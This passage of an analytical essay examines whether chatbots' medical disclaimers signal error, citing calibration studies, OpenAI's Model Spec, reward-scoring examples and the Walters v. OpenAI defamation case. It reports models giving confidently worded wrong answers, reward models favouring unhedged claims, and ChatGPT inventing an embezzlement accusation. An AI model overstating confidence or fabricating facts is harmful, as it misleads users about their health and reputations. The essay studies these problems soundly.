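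On the images, models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to use fewer disclaimers. The correlation between accuracy and disclaimer rate was -0.64, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. It was strongest for mammograms, at -0.70. For chest X-rays and skin images taken separately, it was too weak to rule out chance.

The correlation doesn't show that models add disclaimers to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. It treats each model as a single point, so it doesn't measure which of a model's own answers carry the disclaimer. Here are two invented models that both add disclaimers at random.

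| | Wrong answers | With a disclaimer | Right answers | With a disclaimer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Both together | 50 | 21 | 150 | 39 | 1.6 |

Model A is less accurate and uses more disclaimers, just as in the real data. As with the counts of committed answers, pooling the models produces a link between disclaimers and error that neither model shows on its own. The combined ratio of 1.6 makes a disclaimer a modest warning only for a reader who doesn't know which model wrote the answer.

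The models' release dates alone could also produce the correlation. Newer models tend to be more accurate, and Sharma and colleagues found that they used fewer disclaimers. On the text questions, the disclaimer rate fell steadily from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97%, with averages of 12.4% for models from 2023 and 7.5% for 2024, although the 2022 figure came from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. If developers lost interest in the disclaimer while they improved their models, the two trends would correlate without either causing the other.

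The reported fall in disclaimers for images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, deserves some caution. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, still used a disclaimer on 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A plain average of the four models' published rates is about 10%, which is hard to reconcile with 1.05%.

The correlation doesn't seem to be a general law, either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, put 25 text questions about low back pain to ten models. Their published scores give a correlation of only about -0.12 between a model's accuracy and its disclaimer rate on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same average accuracy score, yet Gemini used a disclaimer in 36% of its answers and Claude in all of them. (The study's definition includes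 advice to consult a doctor, so many of these would count as referrals here.)

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models five cases with spinal scans. The models had trouble reading the scans, yet they added disclaimers less often than on the text questions. On the text questions, 88.4% of the models' recommendations were accurate and 82.8% of answers carried a disclaimer. On the three cases that tested only image reading, the models averaged 1.7 out of 4 for diagnosis. Across all five scan cases, only 28% of answers carried a disclaimer.

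The researchers suspect that safety training has concentrated on text, so images don't trigger the usual cautions. The task may also matter, because the image-reading cases called for a radiology report, which doesn't usually tell its reader to see a doctor. Five deliberately difficult cases aren't enough to confirm either explanation. GPT-4o also included a disclaimer nearly every time it read a hip X-ray, so images don't always suppress it.

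### Severity and the chance of error

Disclaimers can vary from answer to answer without tracking error. Sharma and colleagues found that models used more disclaimers on high-risk images, such as malignant skin lesions and suspicious mammograms, than on low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo used one on 34% of mammograms overall but on 52% of those in the most suspicious category. The disclaimers may have tracked how serious the finding looked, and a serious finding isn't necessarily one that the model has misread.

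Across all models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers to text questions about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its mental health answers and 0.3% of its medication answers. The ibuprofen question falls in the medication category, which had the lowest overall rate, though a wrong answer to it can damage someone's kidneys. Sharma and colleagues didn't report accuracy on the text questions, so their data can't show whether disclaimers were more common where the models made more errors.

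Referrals track severity much more clearly. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist sort the 227 patient queries into 77 of low urgency, 110 of intermediate urgency and 40 of high urgency. GPT-4o then rated each of the 908 responses on the five-level scale described earlier, whose top level is an urgent referral.

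Their counts are detailed enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for urgency. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an urgent referral in response to 9 of the 77 low-urgency queries (12%) and 78 of the 150 others (52%), a ratio of 4.4. For the other three models the ratio was between about 5 and 13, though each of those figures depends on only two urgent referrals for low-urgency queries. A patient who read "go to the emergency department" could reasonably infer that her symptoms were more serious than average.

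Reis and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so a reader can't infer from their data whether the rest of an answer was right. The data also can't be used to test the stock disclaimer. The study counted only the highest level in each response, and a referral ranked above a disclaimer. Because 97% of responses contained a referral, nearly every "I'm not a doctor" went unrecorded.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Sometimes caution follows neither severity nor error. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, a study of requests for homeopathic remedies, refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot. The paper concludes that medical disclaimers had more to do with software changes than with the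 health complaint.

A tester can separate severity from error with pairs of prompts that change them independently.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm a mistake would do | "My vitamin C tablets are 500 mg and I've been told to take 1,000 mg. How many is that?" | "My warfarin tablets are 1 mg and I've been told to take 2 mg. How many is that?" |
| How likely a mistake is | "I'm 78, my kidneys are weak, and I take lisinopril and a water pill. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" | "I take lisinopril. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" |

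Both tablet questions have the answer "two", and a model is about equally likely to get either sum right. But warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. If the model adds disclaimers more often in the warfarin version, they are tracking how harmful a mistake would be rather than how likely it is.

In the ibuprofen pair, the same 78-year-old woman writes both messages, and the tester grades both answers by whether they are right for her. The first message sounds more serious, but the second is more likely to get a wrong answer because it leaves out information the model needs. Disclaimers should therefore appear more often on answers to the first message if they track apparent severity, and on answers to the second if they track error. The tester needs many pairs, several runs of each, and a check that the error rates differ. Replies containing only questions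 about her age and other tablets should go in a separate category, since they give no answer that could be wrong.

### Hedges when a question leaves something out

Sadi and colleagues ran a test like the ibuprofen pair on 142 factual questions, although they measured hedges rather than stock disclaimers. They wrote each question in a clear form and in a form with its main reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". They put both forms to five open-weight models, which anyone can download.

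When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Across both forms of hedge, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones were hedged, a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Hedges were therefore informative about error, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. If a model were wrong only 10% of the time, the same ratio would give a hedged answer about a 20% chance of being wrong.

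Hedges were a weaker warning of error on the incomplete questions, where the models had to guess and readers needed the warning more. On clear questions, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, a ratio of 2.7. On incomplete questions, they hedged 27.3% and 16.4%, a ratio of 1.7. Hedging was a little more common there, but the rate rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

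The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no proprietary models, so the figures may not hold for the most widely used chatbots.

### Stated confidence and internal confidence

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. They also recorded the probability that the model had assigned to the letter it chose. A language model calculates such a probability for every piece of text it might produce next, but users normally don't see it.

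To compare the two measures, they used a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on the model, and internal probability between 0.71 and 0.87. (For comparison, the wording of answers in Sadi and colleagues' study scored 0.56.)

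GPT-4o did best on both measures. At the cut-offs that best separated its right and wrong answers, a low stated confidence was 2.2 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, while a low internal probability was about 4 times as common. Choosing the cut-offs after seeing the data inflates both figures, but the gap between them suggests that the model's internal probabilities contained information about error that its stated confidence did not. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

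Newer models report their confidence more accurately. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The gap was 6 percentage points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, compared with almost 13 for the older GPT-4o. It also varied by subject, averaging about 4 points across models for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

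This is the best evidence that models can state their confidence sensibly, but good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88.6% of the time. A model with that accuracy could report 88.6% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated on average, yet its confidence score would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Boie and colleagues' main measure can't distinguish such a model from one that is confident when right and doubtful when wrong. Their models also stated their confidence because a second prompt asked for it, and most users never ask.

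A warning that is reliable when it appears can still miss nearly every error, and the likelihood ratio doesn't show this. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o gave confidence scores below 8 to 4 of its 71 wrong answers and 1 of its 166 right ones. The ratio is about 9, better than the imaginary caveat's 6, but it is based on only five low-scoring answers, and the other 67 wrong answers all had high confidence scores. Anyone who reports the ratio should also report the two rates used to calculate it.

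Serious mistakes don't necessarily lower a model's stated confidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. Models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence, though the figure ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

A model may use a hedge such as "perhaps" consistently for one level of confidence, even if a human would use it for another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They told each model to hedge when uncertain. To estimate its internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict that sentence. For each hedge, they averaged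 this figure over all the sentences that contained it.

Average confidence was similar across different hedges, even though confidence in individual sentences varied widely. The averages also changed from one task to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average learned for GPT-5 from one set of questions differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets.

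Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the agreement between tasks (on a scale where 1 is an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader may learn something from whether such a model hedges at all, but not much from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly". Even if hedges matched internal confidence perfectly, they might not track error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

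None of these studies measures the stock disclaimer. But they show that hedges and confidence scores, which apply to a particular claim, often track the chance of error only weakly, which makes it harder to assume that the disclaimer tracks it.

### What a constant disclaimer can still do

A defender of "I'm not a doctor" can grant that its ratio is 1 and reply that the disclaimer is meant as the one-off adjustment described earlier, which corrects a user who overrates the whole system, and not as a way to distinguish answers that are more likely to be wrong. If she thinks the model is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%, a disclaimer that lowers her trust makes her beliefs more accurate.

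This reply is sound, and the benefit could be large. In the worked example of 1,000 answers, a user who now distrusts them all could check every one and catch all 100 errors. A user who checked only the answers flagged by the caveat with a ratio of 6 would make 150 checks, catch 60 errors and miss 40. Someone who could end up in hospital because of a single mistake might well prefer to check everything. But that takes ten checks for each error caught, compared with two and a half when checking only the flagged answers, and few people will keep it up.

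The reply also depends on users adjusting their trust by roughly the right amount, but "I'm not a doctor" doesn't tell them how often the model is wrong. Reis and colleagues report that in the experiment behind *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. But that message told them to talk to a physician before acting, which makes it a referral. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and willingness to seek a second opinion. And if a user already overestimates the error rate, believing, for example, that the model is wrong a third of the time, a disclaimer that lowers her trust will make her estimate less accurate.

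## Finding out which pressures produce the disclaimer

If "I'm not a doctor" tells users little about whether an answer is wrong, there must be another reason some models keep writing it. Developers' written rules show what a company asked for, system prompts show what instructions a product adds, and grading rubrics and preference data show what earned a high score. OpenAI's rules are a good place to start because the company publishes them in dated editions, so readers can see what changed.

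### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was the first public draft of the company's rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) published a much longer edition in October 2025. Both contain a passage on legal, medical and financial advice.

| | May 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should hold back | "Regulated advice" | "Definitive advice" that a licensed professional would give best |
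| Whether it must add a disclaimer | Not stated, but any disclaimer should be short | It should add a short disclaimer, a referral, or both |
| What the disclaimer should say | That the model can't provide the regulated advice | That the model is not a professional in that field |
| The company's own interest, stated elsewhere in the document | "Reflect well on OpenAI" | Protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" |

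Under the October wording, a model can comply by giving a referral instead of writing "I'm not a doctor". The reply "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe" meets the requirement for a disclaimer but breaks the rule against definitive advice. A model that had learned the whole rule would not combine the two, but one that had learned only part of it might, since a fixed sentence is easier to learn than when to withhold definitive advice.

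OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies and marks each as compliant or as a violation. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, a reply that opens "I'm not a licensed financial advisor" and then declines to help is a violation. The approved reply says that it can't give direct financial advice but adds that index funds serve most people better than individual shares. This comes fairly close to pairing a disclaimer with a confident answer, though "most people" softens the answer. When a user reports dizziness on standing up, the approved reply explains the likely cause and lists the symptoms that should send the user to a doctor, without mentioning the model's status.

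Another violation is the reply "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" to a user who has mentioned suicide. In these examples, the sentence about professional status appears only in replies that OpenAI rejects. But the first reply also gives almost no help and the second is curt, so the examples don't prove that OpenAI objects to the sentence itself.

OpenAI also ranks its rules by who may override them. A company that builds a product on the model can switch off the rule on regulated advice, but an ordinary user can't. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule at the same level in the February 2025 edition. The guidance on expressing uncertainty is at the lowest level, so the context of a conversation can override it. In principle, a user who plainly wants blunt answers can get the model to drop its hedges but not its disclaimer or referral. OpenAI could have chosen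 this ranking to protect itself, but it could equally have wanted to protect impatient users while letting a hospital's software drop a warning that its readers don't need.

The clearest trace of liability pressure is in the document's opening goals, which already included protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm in the February edition (OpenAI, 2025). But that goal covers everything the models do, and the passage on regulated advice doesn't mention it. Another of the goals, preventing serious harm to users, would justify the same rule.

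A detail in the October edition also suggests that OpenAI doesn't think of the disclaimer as a warning of error. The edition gives wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake a model might make and lists several ways to limit the damage, including checking for errors and expressing uncertainty. The list doesn't include disclaimers about professional status.

### Whether the rule explains the behaviour

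OpenAI published its first Spec in 2024, so the published rule can't have caused the frequent disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues found in their tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2022. An older, unpublished rule might have, because OpenAI said when it released the Spec that parts of the draft came from documentation it had already used in preference training.

The rule's wording grew firmer between the two editions, while disclaimers became rarer. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies stop issuing medical disclaimers* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimer in reply to any of the 500 health questions in Sharma's study. One came from a parent asking whether to call 911 because a child's lips were turning blue. The magazine also quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn on the importance of an explicit guideline from the provider.

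OpenAI already had a rule on regulated advice by then, so a guideline alone evidently didn't keep the stock sentence in the answers. We can't tell whether GPT-4.5 broke the rule, because the October wording allows a referral in place of a disclaimer, and Sharma and colleagues didn't count referrals. The answer the parent needed, "yes, call 911", is a referral. GPT-5.6 Sol never gave the stock disclaimer but usually gave a referral, which fits the October wording well.

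That fit is only suggestive. In a post about the Spec, OpenAI says it partly describes how its models behave and partly sets a target for training. OpenAI also acknowledges in the October edition that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The Spec also covers only one developer. Models from Alibaba, xAI and Google produced most of the disclaimers that Flathers and colleagues found, and explaining those would require repeating the exercise with those companies' rules.

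### Separating the prompt from the training

A developer can change how often a product uses disclaimers by editing the system prompt, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt edit in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. A count of disclaimers made through the API, with no system prompt, would have missed any effect of that edit on disclaimers in ChatGPT.

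Some developers publish their prompts, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps, and this makes a simple test possible. A researcher puts the same questions to the model three times:

1. with the full published prompt
2. with the same prompt minus any sentences about advice, caveats or disclaimers
3. with no system prompt

If the disclaimer rate falls between the first run and the second, the deleted sentences were producing some of the disclaimers. Any disclaimers that remain in the third run come from training.

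For some models, the developer releases the base model, which has learned only to predict text, as well as the finished chatbot. If the base model already writes "I'm not a doctor, but" about as often as the chatbot, a habit copied from the training text is enough to explain the disclaimer. A jump after preference training would mean that raters, or the rules they followed, had encouraged it. The comparison needs care because a base model continues whatever text it receives. If the researcher formats the question as a health forum post, the model may supply the disclaimers that people write there.

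Even a clear jump wouldn't show whether raters liked the disclaimer or had been told to reward it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it intended its Model Spec to guide the people who label its training data. A rater who picks the answer with the disclaimer may be applying the company's rule, and the company may have written that rule on legal advice. Approval pressure and liability pressure can therefore produce identical ratings. To separate them, a researcher would need the raters' instructions, or a second group of raters who had none.

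### What raters rewarded in 2023

The best-known evidence on approval pressure is now a few years old. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point in training when models start to sound sure. They sorted wording into "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain it's", and "weakeners", such as "I think it's", and counted an answer with neither as a plain statement.

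They first compared models from different stages of training. The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 used more weakeners than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 trained on example answers but not on ratings. In the versions that had gone through preference training, strengtheners were more common.

They then tested a reward model, the model that scores answers during preference training. The question was always "What is the capital of...?" for some country, and only the phrasing of the reply varied. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" scored about three points lower, at 0.82, and replies with weakeners, which express doubt, scored -1.86. Training a model against these scores would push it towards unqualified statements.

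Finally, Zhou and colleagues examined the human ratings used to train that reward model, where the evidence is weaker. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than those with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

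These gaps are small, and hedging may not be the cause. People and models tend to hedge when they are less sure, so hedged texts may contain more mistakes, and raters may have rejected them for the mistakes. The reward model test avoids this problem because it varied only the phrasing, but it covers just one public reward model and questions about capital cities.

The study also measured words that strengthen or weaken a claim, not sentences about the speaker's status. Its results help explain why the confident answer carries no hedge, but they don't show whether raters like, dislike or ignore "I'm not a doctor". A researcher could test this by showing raters pairs of answers that are identical except for that sentence, with half of the pairs right and half wrong. The share of raters who prefer the version with the sentence would show whether it makes an answer more popular, and comparing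 the right and wrong pairs would show whether it helps wrong answers more.

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said that the update reflected user feedback. So approval pressure does act on caveats, at least in ChatGPT, and it seems to act on excessive bluntness as well. OpenAI didn't say which caveats it would reduce. Stock disclaimers are obvious candidates, but users who find caveats tiresome may also complain about ones they need. The update came too late to explain the decline that Sharma and colleagues had measured by early 2025.

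### A scoring rule that produces the pairing

Training could favour pairing a committed claim with a disclaimer even if nobody asked for that combination. If a grader gives 2 points for a committed claim and 1 for a hedged claim, and adds 1 to either for a disclaimer, a committed claim with a disclaimer scores highest, at 3 points.

| Reply to the ibuprofen question | Claim | Disclaimer | Total |
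|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe." | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Yes, that is safe." | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "I'm not a doctor, but that is probably safe." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "That is probably safe." | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A confident answer paired with a stock disclaimer scores highest for both the healthy woman of forty and the woman of seventy-eight on a water pill, because the scoring doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

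Checking the facts is not enough to fix this. If the grader adds 5 points for a true claim, all four replies gain 5 points when ibuprofen is safe for the user and nothing when it isn't. This improves the grading by giving the model a reason to prefer true claims, but a confident answer paired with a disclaimer still scores highest, whatever the claim.

The wording changes only if the score for a hedge depends on whether the claim is right. The October Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI doesn't assign points to these outcomes, and the choice of points matters a great deal.

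Suppose a model earns 4 points for committing to a right answer, 3 for hedging a right answer, 2 for giving no answer, 1 for hedging a wrong answer and 0 for committing to a wrong answer. With a 70% chance of being right, it averages 2.8 points if it commits (0.7 × 4), 2.4 if it hedges (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) and 2 if it gives no answer. With a 40% chance, the averages are 1.6, 1.8 and 2. When the points are evenly spaced, hedging never beats both alternatives. The model scores best by committing when it is more likely right than wrong and giving no answer otherwise.

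Now suppose a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning 0. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, a confident answer averages only 1.6 points (0.7 × 4 - 0.3 × 4), so hedging is best at 2.4. With these numbers, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between 50% and about 83%. Both sets of points follow OpenAI's ranking, but a model learns to hedge only under the second.

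If a disclaimer earns a point whether the answer is right or wrong, training favors adding it to every answer. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, because it is as common on right answers as on wrong ones. If it instead lost a point on right answers and gained one on wrong answers, a model that could estimate whether its answers were right would add it only to the doubtful ones. A disclaimer on nearly every answer could therefore come from a flat reward, but it could also come from a fixed rule or a copied habit.

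Anyone can check what a real rubric rewards. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, scores answers to health questions against criteria that doctors wrote. A researcher could sort the criteria into those that reward referrals, hedges, specific caveats and stock disclaimers, and add up the points for each group. She could then score a batch of answers with and without the sentence "I'm not a doctor". If the totals match, the rubric doesn't reward the sentence. She would still need to know whether the developer trained the model on the rubric or only tested with it.

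### Why so many models dropped the sentence

If a disclaimer reliably earned a point, as in the scoring example, models would have learned to use it almost every time. But the typical model in the count by Flathers and colleagues rarely used it, so for many current models the disclaimer must earn very little or lose points.

The referral is one possible explanation. Suppose a rubric gives a single point for "a disclaimer or a referral", as the scoring item in *WildSEEK* effectively does and as the "and/or" in OpenAI's rule suggests. Suppose also that raters find the stock disclaimer slightly tiresome and take off 0.2 points for it.

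| Committed answer with | Claim | Disclaimer or referral | Tiresome sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclaimer only | 2 | 1 | -0.2 | 2.8 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | -0.2 | 2.8 |
| Referral only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The referral on its own comes out ahead, but only because of a mild dislike of the stock sentence. This matches models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which often refer people to doctors but almost never say that they aren't doctors themselves. Older models already referred people about as often, so the disclaimer could become redundant without referrals becoming more common. Raters only had to start disliking the extra sentence, or developers had to stop rewarding it separately.

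Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI also rejects sample replies in which the model deflects a compliment or a friendly question by announcing that it is a language model. It tells the model not to comment on itself when it declines a request. A developer who trains a model not to say "I'm a large language model and I don't have feelings" may well also make it less likely to say "I'm an AI and not a doctor."

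The company could also have come to rely on notices outside the answer instead of disclaimers within it. The October Spec says that ChatGPT carries a general disclaimer, independent of the model's responses, asking users to check important facts. A line at the bottom of the screen applies to every answer without lowering any answer's score for style.

OpenAI's terms show that the company handles its legal exposure separately from the model's wording. In October 2025 it revised its usage policies on legal and medical advice without changing how ChatGPT answered. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interprets the revision as part of an effort to protect OpenAI from liability, and notes that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that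 earlier policies had included similar warnings, and that OpenAI said it made the update to create a single set of policies for all its products.

This supports the idea that the company feels liability pressure, but weakens the idea that this pressure explains the disclaimer in the answer. If the terms and the on-screen notice satisfy the lawyers, the model doesn't need to repeat the warning. To show that these notices replaced the disclaimer, though, someone would have to show that disclaimers became less common after the notices appeared or became more prominent. Comparing products with and without a notice would be of limited help, because developers seem to train a model to behave the same way everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol left the disclaimer out even in the programming interface, where no such notice appears.

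None of this explains Qwen 3.5 Plus, which kept the disclaimer in most of its answers, even those to clinicians. It seems more likely that this model was following a fixed rule, or had been rewarded for including the disclaimer whoever was reading, than that it was judging who needed it.

### An experiment on causes

Documents show which pressures existed, and an experiment can then test which features of a conversation affect whether the disclaimer appears. The experimenter keeps the evidence for the answer fixed while changing who is asking, how much is at stake or where the user lives, then keeps those fixed and changes the evidence.

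An invented medicine makes this practical, because the model's only information about it is in the prompt. The researcher writes a short patient leaflet with a clear maximum dose and pastes it into every prompt. The user asks whether she can take two tablets at once.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A patient's daughter asks | The patient's pharmacist asks |
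| What the user knows | She says nothing about the chatbot | She says, "I know you're a program and not a doctor" |
| Stakes | The leaflet says that too much causes mild nausea | The leaflet says that too much causes liver failure |
| Profession | The leaflet is for a medicine | The leaflet is for a garden chemical, with the same danger and the same limit |
| Jurisdiction | The user lives where the developer has little legal exposure | She lives where it has a lot |
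| Evidence | The leaflet gives the maximum dose | The line with the maximum dose is missing |

In the first five rows, the answer is equally easy to find in both versions, so doubt about the answer can't explain a change in the disclaimer rate. The daughter and the pharmacist also give the same facts, unlike the relatives and clinicians in the prompts by Flathers and colleagues.

A lower rate for the pharmacist would show that the disclaimer depends on the reader, but several explanations predict that. The second row helps distinguish some of them. An honest notice of scope should disappear once the user has said she knows she is talking to a program, because she no longer needs it. The disclaimer should remain if the company wants it on record or a fixed rule requires it.

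If the rate is higher when the leaflet mentions liver failure, the disclaimer depends on how severe the possible harm is. Asking about the garden chemical shows whether danger alone is enough to produce it. If the disclaimer appears for the medicine but not for an equally dangerous chemical, the trigger is the existence of a licensed profession. That would fit a rule like OpenAI's, but also a habit copied from people, who say "I'm not a doctor" much more often than "I'm not a chemist".

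Comparing disclaimer rates across jurisdictions is the most direct test of liability pressure, and the easiest to misread. A lawyer should rank the jurisdictions by legal exposure before the experiment starts, because otherwise a difference in either direction could be taken as support. A higher rate where exposure is greater would be good evidence that legal exposure, or something closely linked to it, affects the disclaimer. An equal rate everywhere wouldn't rule out liability pressure, because a developer may train the model to be equally cautious worldwide.

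The last row tests the claim that the disclaimer conveys no uncertainty. A good answer would say that the dose is missing. If disclaimers become more common when it is missing, the claim is wrong for that model. If only hedges become more common, the model is adjusting its wording to the missing dose, but not by adding disclaimers. If neither changes, the researcher should check whether the answers got worse, because the model may have guessed a dose without indicating that it was missing.

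As with the cross-tabulation, the best models to test are those that use the disclaimer about half the time, because their rate has room to rise or fall. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 40% takes roughly 400 answers for each version, ideally spread over many leaflets. For a model that never uses the disclaimer, the researcher can use the same design to test referrals.

### Why the results don't reveal an intention

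Suppose the disclaimer turned out to be more common where lawsuits are more likely. Text about those places may contain more disclaimers, and a model that learned from such text could reproduce the pattern without instruction from anyone. Raters who live there may also expect the disclaimer and reward it. The result would therefore not support the claim that the model was protecting itself or that the company had told it to.

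The developer's reasons are just as hard to infer from the answers. A lawyer may have asked for the disclaimer to limit claims, a doctor may have wanted it to protect patients, and raters may have liked it because it sounded modest. All of them would have pushed the model towards the same words. We would need the company's instructions to raters, drafts of its rules, or records of why it changed them to establish what it intended. The closest OpenAI has published to such a record is its goal of avoiding legal harm, which it doesn't connect to the disclaimer.

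## Judging what legal protection the disclaimer gives

Few courts have ruled on the legal effect of chatbot disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor", and the outcome depends on the kind of claim and the country. Anyone judging a particular disclaimer can still learn a good deal by asking four questions in order:

1. What is the legal claim?
2. Where does the disclaimer stand: in the answer, on the screen around it, or in the terms of use?
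3. How specific is it about what could go wrong?
4. Does the answer contradict it?

The legal claim is the first thing to identify because it determines what a warning can achieve. The table is a rough guide, and the details vary from place to place.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | What a warning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement harmed her reputation and, in the US, the publisher was at fault | Persuade a court that readers would not take the statement as fact |
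| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this injured her | Count as part of the care taken, or shift some of the blame to the user |
| Failure to warn | The product had a danger that its maker should have warned about | Defeat the claim if the warning was adequate |
| Consumer deception | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them | Correct the false impression, if people notice and understand it |
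| Unlicensed practice | The defendant did work that the law reserves for licensed professionals | Show that the defendant did not pose as a professional |

In the last row, "I'm not a doctor" could even hurt the company. It is a good reply to an accusation of impersonating a doctor. But if the accusation is practising medicine without a licence, the disclaimer is an admission that there was no licence, which is half of the accusation.

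Suppose the 78-year-old woman takes the ibuprofen, her kidneys fail, and she sues for negligence. The disclaimer appeared right beside the advice, which helps the company. But it didn't mention kidneys or water pills, and a defence that she accepted the risk would normally require that she knew what it was. The words "yes, that is safe" also implied that there was no risk. The disclaimer and the advice at least don't contradict each other. "This is not medical advice, but yes, take two tablets" would be worse for the company, because the second half is the medical advice that the first half denies giving.

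If she lived in the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 would prevent the company from using a contract term or a notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Under the Act, knowing about the notice does not by itself mean that a consumer has accepted the risk. American states vary more, and many enforce such waivers for some activities but not for others.

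The European Union's new product liability directive will cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies won't be able to exclude that liability by contract. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it is unclear whether bad advice from a chatbot would count as a defect in the software.

### What the warnings did in *Walters v. OpenAI*

The leading American ruling on chatbot warnings came in a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he first pasted in parts of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarized accurately. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open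 links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary anyway. In this version, the lawsuit accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling from the foundation.

Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was made up and, the ABA Journal reports, never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court.

Riehl had met warnings in several places. OpenAI's own court filing, available through Law360, describes three of them:

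- A line under the text box said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".
- A notice at login said that the system might generate "misleading or incorrect information" and was "not intended to give advice".
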